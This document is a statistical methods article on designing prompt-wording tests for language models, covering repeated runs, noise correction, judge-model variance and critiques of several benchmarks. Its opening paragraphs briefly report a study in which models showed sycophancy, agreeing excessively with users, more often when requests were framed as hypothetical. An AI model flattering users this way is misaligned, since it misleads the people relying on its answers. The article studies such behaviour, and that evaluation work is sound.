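In a five-day project posted on an online forum, trainee researchers reworded prompts in tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each of its 26 variations four times. The effects were mostly inconsistent across models, except that framing a request as hypothetical tended to increase sycophancy, especially in less capable models.

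On the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly all the models' scores more than repetition did. The evidence was weaker for the other two tests. Each used only two original prompts and four runs per variation, so a model's score under a variation came from eight yes-or-no judgements and could have a standard error as high as 18 percentage points. The inconsistent effects could therefore reflect real differences between models, sampling noise or both, and there was too little repetition to separate them reliably for each model.

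### The judge's contribution

Checking whether a judge gives the same score twice is not enough, because a consistently wrong judge would also pass. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, which made it perfectly reliable by that measure. The main experiment instead uses three phrasings of the scoring instruction for 210 responses.

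In an experiment based on AILuminate, a benchmark of unsafe responses, Messing had three judges repeatedly assess the same 141 responses under five wordings of the judging instructions. The responses came from four models answering 36 prompts, with three refusals removed. Because the prompts and responses stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't measure how sensitive the four models are to prompt wording or how much their answers vary from run to run.

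Choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. These percentages describe uncertainty in the average, not variation in individual verdicts. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from wordings that affected some judges differently from others. So wording affected individual judges, but its effects largely cancelled out across the three.

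Differences between repeated verdicts from the same judge also contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, because this noise averages out over 141 responses, while the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one doesn't. About 94% of the responses received a safe rating, and most of the disagreement concerned the few borderline ones. The exact shares are uncertain with only three judges, but judge-related differences made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge.

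More items can even make the result misleadingly precise. In a simulation with conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Messing compared the verdicts of one judge under one wording with the average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 conversations, the single judge's 95% confidence interval contained that average only 78% of the time. Adding conversations narrowed the interval around that judge's own average rather than the average over all judges and wordings.

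If the same judge scores every prompt variant, a constant tendency to score high or low cancels out of the score drop between variants, but a preference for a style that one prompt encourages, such as longer answers, does not. Haase and colleagues found that longer ideas tended to receive higher originality scores (correlation 0.35). A prompt that only makes answers longer could therefore appear to make them more original, and more runs would reproduce the same biased difference.

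### When one run is least informative

One run is least informative when a study tests a small edit on a single open-ended task or borderline request and the score depends on one choice, such as whether to refuse. The study then has no other items to average over, and the score doesn't draw on many ideas within the answer, which would make it more stable.

One run per prompt can be enough even when answers are open-ended. A strong creative instruction can have an effect far larger than the noise, and a survey simulation can average one answer from each of many respondents. But for an individual model, the smaller edits used in robustness benchmarks can have less effect than rerunning the same prompt. If the judge is also unreliable, the test needs different judges or judging instructions as well as more runs.

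## How to design and analyse a prompt test with repeated sampling

To estimate a model's average accuracy over many wordings, a researcher learns more from trying a new wording than from repeating an old one. But estimating how often the model answers a particular question correctly under a particular prompt requires running that prompt on that question repeatedly.

| Quantity wanted | Repeated runs | Other requirements |
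|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over many wordings | Unnecessary | Many variants |
| Average drop from one particular edit | Optional, but they add precision | The same items under both prompts |
| Variation in accuracy between wordings | At least two runs in some conditions | Ten or more variants |
| Accuracy under the worst wording | A retest after choosing the wording | Ideally, new items for the retest |
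| Reliability on a single item | Dozens under each prompt | None |
| Greedy accuracy | Unnecessary | The number format and server load of the real system |

Testing a single question needs the most runs because there are no other questions to average over. If an edit lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.7 to 0.5, a test needs about 90 runs under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

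### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model answers $N$ items under $V$ prompt variants, with $K$ runs in each condition. The variants' scores will differ partly because the wording matters and partly by chance. Subtracting the variance that chance contributes gives an estimate of the real differences:

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = s^2 - \frac{\bar{w}}{NK}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the $V$ scores, and $\bar{w}$ is the within-condition variance, $p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})$, averaged over all conditions. The result, $\hat{\tau}$, estimates the standard deviation of the variants' expected accuracies on these items.

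In a test with 200 items and one run per condition, the scores might have a variance of 0.0010, which is a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If $\bar{w}$ is 0.15, noise contributes 0.15/200 = 0.00075 of that variance. That leaves 0.00025 for the prompt effect, which is a standard deviation of 1.6 points, half that of the raw scores.

The 0.15 has to be estimated from repeated runs. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the $K$ answers in a condition is correct, the unbiased estimate of that condition's variance is $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. With two runs, this estimate is 0.5 if exactly one answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average over conditions, $\bar{w}$, is half the share of conditions in which the two runs differ in correctness.

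The factor $K/(K-1)$ matters because leaving it out biases every item in the same direction, and adding items doesn't remove that bias. In a test by Wang with five answers per question, omitting a correction of this kind led to errors of about 70% in the estimated data noise between two models, even with 2,000 questions.

Wang also gives a theoretical rule that implies a first guess for $\bar{w}$ of half of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's overall accuracy. This is about 0.105 for a model that scores 70%, but the guess can be far off. The standard errors that Zhang and colleagues report for 50 samples per question imply values from about 0.02, for Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, to 0.19, for Ministral 8B on MuSR. Across their 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the implied value ranges from a third of the guess to one and a half times the guess. So 0.15 is realistic for a small model on hard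 reasoning questions but much too high for a strong model on school maths.

A short pilot is a better guide. In the coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs on half the problems estimated the split between run noise and problem difficulty almost as well as five runs.

The corrected figure is still imprecise when there are few variants. In the example, the observed variance is a third larger than noise alone would produce on average. With ten variants, chance would produce a variance at least that large about 20% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of any prompt effect. With 100 variants, chance would do so less than 2% of the time. The estimate can also be negative when the true effect is small. Rounding each negative value up to zero before averaging over several models would make the average too high.

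By the same figures, only a quarter of the observed variance is real (0.00025 out of 0.0010), so only about a quarter of an individual variant's distance from the average should remain in a retest. With five runs per condition, the share would be 62.5%.

Choosing the best of several results exploits noise in the scores. In a simulation by Messing, developers submitted 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. When one judge model with one prompt replaced the human voters, the expected gain was 56 points on the site's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

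#### What a crossed design can do with one run

If every item appears under every variant, a different correction works even with one run per condition. The researcher removes each item's average and each variant's average from the results and treats the remaining variance as noise. This noise includes both random variation between runs and any tendency of a wording to help on some items and hurt on others. Subtracting it therefore estimates how much the wordings would differ over a very large set of similar items. The estimate doesn't show how much they differ on these 200 items, or whether particular answers changed because of the wording or by chance.

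### Running the original prompt again

The simplest safeguard is to send the original prompt a second time and treat the new answers as if they came from another variant. Because the prompt has not changed, any apparent drop in score, changed answer or change in ranking between the two runs is noise. The repeated prompt has to go through the same software and scoring as the edited ones, preferably mixed in with them, so that changes in server load or in the model service affect both.

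Running the edited prompt twice as well makes it possible to measure the edit's effect on individual items. If an original and an edited prompt disagree about whether an item is right more often than two runs of the same prompt do, the excess has a simple interpretation:

$$D_{vw} - \frac{D_{vv}+D_{ww}}{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{iv}-p_{iw})^2$$

$D_{vw}$ is the expected share of items on which a run of prompt $v$ and a run of prompt $w$ differ, and $D_{vv}$ and $D_{ww}$ are the shares for two runs of the same prompt. If, out of 2,000 items, two runs of the original prompt differ on 600, two runs of the edited prompt also differ on 600, and a run of each differ on 680, the excess is 80 items, or a share of 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the edit typically changed the probability of a correct answer by about 20 percentage points, although 600 of the 680 differences would be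 expected without any edit.

Repeating the prompt also reveals problems that affect a whole run. Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst of 50 single runs. The gap was 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, which is what independent draws would produce given the model's item-level variance. It was 18.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas independent draws would produce about 3. Something must have affected many answers in the same run, such as a fault in the software or in answer extraction.

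The formula for $\bar{w}$ would miss this, because it assumes that the random draws for different items are independent. Wang notes that the formula and the variance of total scores agree only if that assumption holds. Calculating $\bar{w}$ from the items is still more precise than using the variance of a few total scores, and checking afterwards that the total scores vary by about the expected amount tests the independence assumption.

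Chance alone produces a wider gap among 15 scores than between two, so it is unfair to compare the spread of 15 edited prompts with a single repeat of the original. The researcher could run 15 copies of the original, which requires many more model runs, or estimate $\bar{w}$ from one repeat and simulate the spread that 15 identical prompts would produce.

The control also works with greedy decoding, where it measures the effect of rounding and server load. It can't detect a scoring method that consistently favours one wording, because that bias would be the same in every run.

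### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Messing gives a formula for predicting the error of a planned test from the variances found in a pilot. The full version has terms for temperatures and for several models or judges. For one model at one temperature, scored without a judge, it reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVK},$$

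where $\hat{\theta}$ is the average score over all items, variants and runs. Repeating a prompt reduces only the last term. A new variant reduces every term except the one for items, and a new item reduces every term except the one for prompts.

If the result concerns only the items in the benchmark, the item term disappears, the two prompt terms combine into $\tau^2/V$, and the run term is $\bar{w}/(NVK)$. The table uses the variances from the example above, with 200 items and 8,000 calls. The last column shows how often noise alone would produce as much variance between the variants' scores as this prompt effect typically would, assuming the researcher knows $\bar{w}$.

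| Variants × runs | Standard error of the average | Noise as a share of the variance between scores | Probability under noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 0.50 points | 75% | 8% |
| 20 × 2 | 0.56 points | 60% | 3% |
| 8 × 5 | 0.71 points | 37.5% | 1% |
| 1 × 40 | 1.64 points | Not measurable | Not measurable |

All four designs collect 8,000 answers, so the run term is the same in each. The average is most precise with 40 variants because it then depends least on the choice of wordings. The designs rank in the opposite order for showing that wording matters at all, because more runs per variant make each variant's score more reliable.

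One run per variant is therefore efficient for estimating an average, but it does not provide a value for $\bar{w}$. To estimate it, the researcher can use 39 variants instead of 40, which frees 200 calls, enough to repeat about five items under each variant. The standard error rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 points, and the repeated answers give an estimate of the noise that covers every wording.

The calculation leaves out the cost of writing and checking variants. With the same variances, a second run becomes better value than more variants once preparing a variant costs as much as about 130 model calls. Zhou and colleagues make the equivalent calculation for items, since a coding problem with reliable tests is expensive to produce. Under their formula, the ideal number of runs exceeds one once a problem costs more than about 3.5 generations. Because runs come in whole numbers, however, a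 second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven generations.

#### Evidence from MMLU

Messing compared three ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 MMLU questions, simulating each one 1,000 times for every model and temperature. The first used three calls per question, all with the same prompt. The second used one call per question, so it covered more questions. The third, a guided design, used a pilot on 30 questions to decide what to add next.

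The guided design added questions first, because they accounted for about 80% of the variance, and added prompts only after it had used every question. Three repeats of one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design, depending on the budget. The single-run design couldn't improve once it had used every question, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the guided design.

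The comparison is convincing about repetition but less so about the value of adding prompts, because the pool had only 200 questions. MMLU has about 14,000, so a real evaluator could have kept adding questions. The target was also an average score, but the two-thirds of calls used for repeats would have been useful for measuring run noise or the reliability of individual answers.

If a judge model scores the answers, the test design must also specify how many judges to use. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts, with no repeats, would reduce the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats would reduce the error by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-judge, one-prompt design.

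*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows why agreement between repeated runs can mislead when each answer needs its own score. Kishore simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models under four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 after taking into account the choice of model and wording. Five runs of one prompt raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of the four wordings raised it to 0.84 with one fewer call. Two wordings on each of two models gave 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example demonstrates the method and is not evidence about real models.

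### The benchmark's items or new ones

Dropping the item term makes sense only if the researcher is interested only in those particular items. In the example, a model that scores about 70% with $\bar{w}$ at 0.15 would have an item variance of about 0.06, which adds 0.0003 to the variance of the average over 200 items. The standard error for similar new questions is then 1.80 points with 40 variants and one run, and 1.87 with eight variants and five runs, so the choice between the two designs hardly matters. Spending the same 8,000 calls on 1,000 items under eight variants would reduce the standard error to about 1.05 points.

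*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centres on the distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's online summary, *New Report* (2026), explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

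Error bars can be badly wrong if they confuse uncertainty about new problems with uncertainty about the tested ones. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results for each model and prompt, from 99 problems with five runs each. Treating these results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide for the 99 tested. For conclusions about new problems, the usual remedy is to resample whole problems, keeping all the answers to each one together. If the conclusions also cover new wordings, the wordings need resampling too.

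Intervals based only on reruns can be much too narrow. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing recalculated them to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the choice of software that runs the model, which plays a similar role to a prompt variant, and all 16 pairs then overlapped.

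Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which works with the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the probability. NIST's summary describes the model in terms of questions and repeated answers. A version for a prompt test would also need terms for the wording, for example

$$\log\frac{p_{iv}}{1-p_{iv}} = \mu + a_i + b_v + c_{iv},$$

where $a_i$ is how easy the item is, $b_v$ is the general effect of the variant, and $c_{iv}$ is its extra effect on that item. With log-odds, a damaging edit can't push a probability below zero, and it naturally has less effect on items that the model nearly always gets right. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 takes a probability of 0.50 down to 0.38 but one of 0.95 only to 0.92.

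The choice of scale affects the results. When Messing repeated the MMLU analysis with log-odds, the prompt's share of the variance rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Both shares are small, but a difference of this size would matter when comparing two studies.

The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about logical fallacies and one about reading tables. NIST reports that their answers to the same question were less consistent on the logical fallacies task. Repeated runs would therefore improve a prompt test more on that task, which the average scores don't show.

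### How many wordings to test

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to choose the number of prompt variants. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the set of allowed changes, such as rewording the instructions or reordering the options.
3. Run a reference model on a large number of random variants (they use 100), and find the smallest number of variants whose average is usually close enough to the average of all 100.
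4. Test every model on that many variants, and report the distribution of scores.

They applied it to five leading models of the time on three benchmarks. The number of variants needed depended on the model and the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B, so the number found on a cheap model could be used for an expensive one, at least within the same family.

The recipe is easy to follow but tends to give too few variants. As the subset grows towards 100, its average has to approach the average of all 100, even if that differs from the average over all possible wordings. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as in the earlier example, using subsets drawn from the 100 variants would give 28 as the number required, but 39 are needed.

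The recipe also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of prompt sensitivity. Lior and colleagues require the variance of the scores to be accurate to within 0.01, the same tolerance as for the average. But a standard deviation of 10 points is a variance of only 0.01, so an estimate of zero would pass for a model whose scores varied that much. In Kishore's example with four wordings, the 95% interval for the prompt variance ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore advises using six to ten wordings, but even with ten, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of normally distributed scores runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

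Sampling noise makes the published comparison of models harder to interpret. Lior and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, DeepSeek-V3 at 0.3, Grok 3 at 0.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B at 0. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a within-condition variance of 0.15 would give GPT-4o's scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points even if the prompt wording had no effect, while Claude's scores would have little of this noise. On SimpleQA, each prompt variant also used a different random 1,000 of about 4,000 questions. For a model that gets 40% right, the change of questions alone adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Lior and colleagues compared greedy and sampled answers only for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and left the effect of decoding to future work.

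#### Estimating the distribution from a small sample

Testing 100 variants on every item often takes too much compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which tests each variant on a small share of the items and predicts the remaining results. Its model is similar to the log-odds equation above, but without the term $c_{iv}$. The probability of a correct answer depends on how good the variant is and how hard the item is, so each answer helps to estimate both. PromptEval balances the sampling so that every variant gets about the same number of tests, and so does every item.

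On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this is roughly 280 answers per template. The median of the distribution is a typical result, the 95th percentile is what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile is what someone inexperienced might get. These percentiles depend less on the number of templates than the best and worst scores do.

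PromptEval uses one result for each pair of template and item to estimate the scores that a full single-run test would have produced. If the model samples its answers, those scores include sampling noise. If $\bar{w}$ is 0.15, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points on all of MMLU, but 2.7 points on a 200-item benchmark, where even a perfect estimate of the distribution of scores would be too wide. Repeating some of the pairs would show how much of the width is due to noise.

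### Using probabilities instead of repeated runs

When a model answers with a single letter, the probability of the correct letter can replace repeated runs. Longer answers are harder, but *POSIX* (2024) introduces a sensitivity index that uses the probability of the whole response. If a model isn't sensitive to wording, a response it gave to one prompt should be about as probable after an equivalent prompt. The index ignores whether the response is correct, so it can also measure sensitivity on open-ended tasks. By this measure, larger models and instruction-tuned models were not necessarily less sensitive, but adding even one worked example to the prompt made models much less sensitive.

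The probability of a particular text is a poor guide to accuracy when many texts lead to the same answer. If an edit makes each token of a 500-token solution 1% less likely, the whole solution becomes more than 99% less likely, but the model may write a different solution with the same final answer. Dividing the change by the number of tokens makes long and short responses comparable, but it doesn't show whether the new solutions are right.

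*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines probabilities with repeated runs. Its method, PromptSE, rewrites programming tasks in different emotional and personal styles, such as a frustrated or an excited developer's. A model writes 16 programs for each prompt, and each program that passes the tests counts in proportion to its probability. This weighting was meant to distinguish confident solutions from lucky guesses, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, and it changes what the score measures.

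Sampling already produces probable programs more often, so weighting the samples by probability counts it twice. Suppose a model writes one wrong program 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over 600 different correct ones, each with a probability of 0.001. The model succeeds 60% of the time, but 16 typical samples would get a weighted score of about 0.4%, because the wrong program has 400 times the weight of each correct one. Weighting therefore moves the score closer to what greedy decoding would give.

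Closed models often don't reveal token probabilities, so Ma and colleagues also offer a version that uses only the share of the 16 programs that pass. Across 14 open-weight models, its stability scores correlated at 0.72 with those of the full method. The simpler version is better for estimating expected accuracy, because repeated runs are meant to measure the unweighted share of successes.

Neither version subtracts sampling noise. The full method averages the absolute differences between the original prompt's score and the variants' scores, and noise always makes absolute differences larger. With simple pass rates and a task that a model solves half the time, two sets of 16 runs of the same prompt would differ by about 14 percentage points on average. A model with many such tasks would look sensitive to wording even if it weren't, while a model that nearly always failed would look stable.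 (The formula that combines the differences into one score from 0 to 1 also has weights that add up to two thirds, so a perfectly stable model would score 0.67.)

### Published claims that repeated runs would affect

Haase and colleagues' warning about single samples applies more to some published claims than to others. The table shows what would probably happen to five kinds of claim if researchers repeated the tests with several runs per condition and subtracted the noise. It assumes the original answers were sampled. If they were greedy, the effect of the wording could turn out larger or smaller.

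| Claim | Published example | Effect of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | The worst kind of damage to words cost each of eight models 6.5 to 9.4 points (Romanou and colleagues) | Leave it nearly unchanged, with a narrower margin of error |
| Spread | 18 points between the best and worst of 17 prompts (*From Canonical to Complex*) | Shrink it, to roughly 12 to 14 points by the noise correction |
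| Ranking change | A single edit changed the order of six models in 63% of cases (Romanou and colleagues) | Make it testable against the rate for two runs of the original prompt; probably shrink it, since most of the changes were between close rivals |
| Prompt share of variance | About half for most open-weight models (Romanou and colleagues) | Shrink it by an unknown amount; in Messing's April data, a share of 30% would fall to about 10% |
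| Worst prompt | An average of 9.4% for the worst wording of each request, against 54.9% for the best (Cao and colleagues) | Raise the worst score and lower the best; new answers to the chosen wordings would show by how much |
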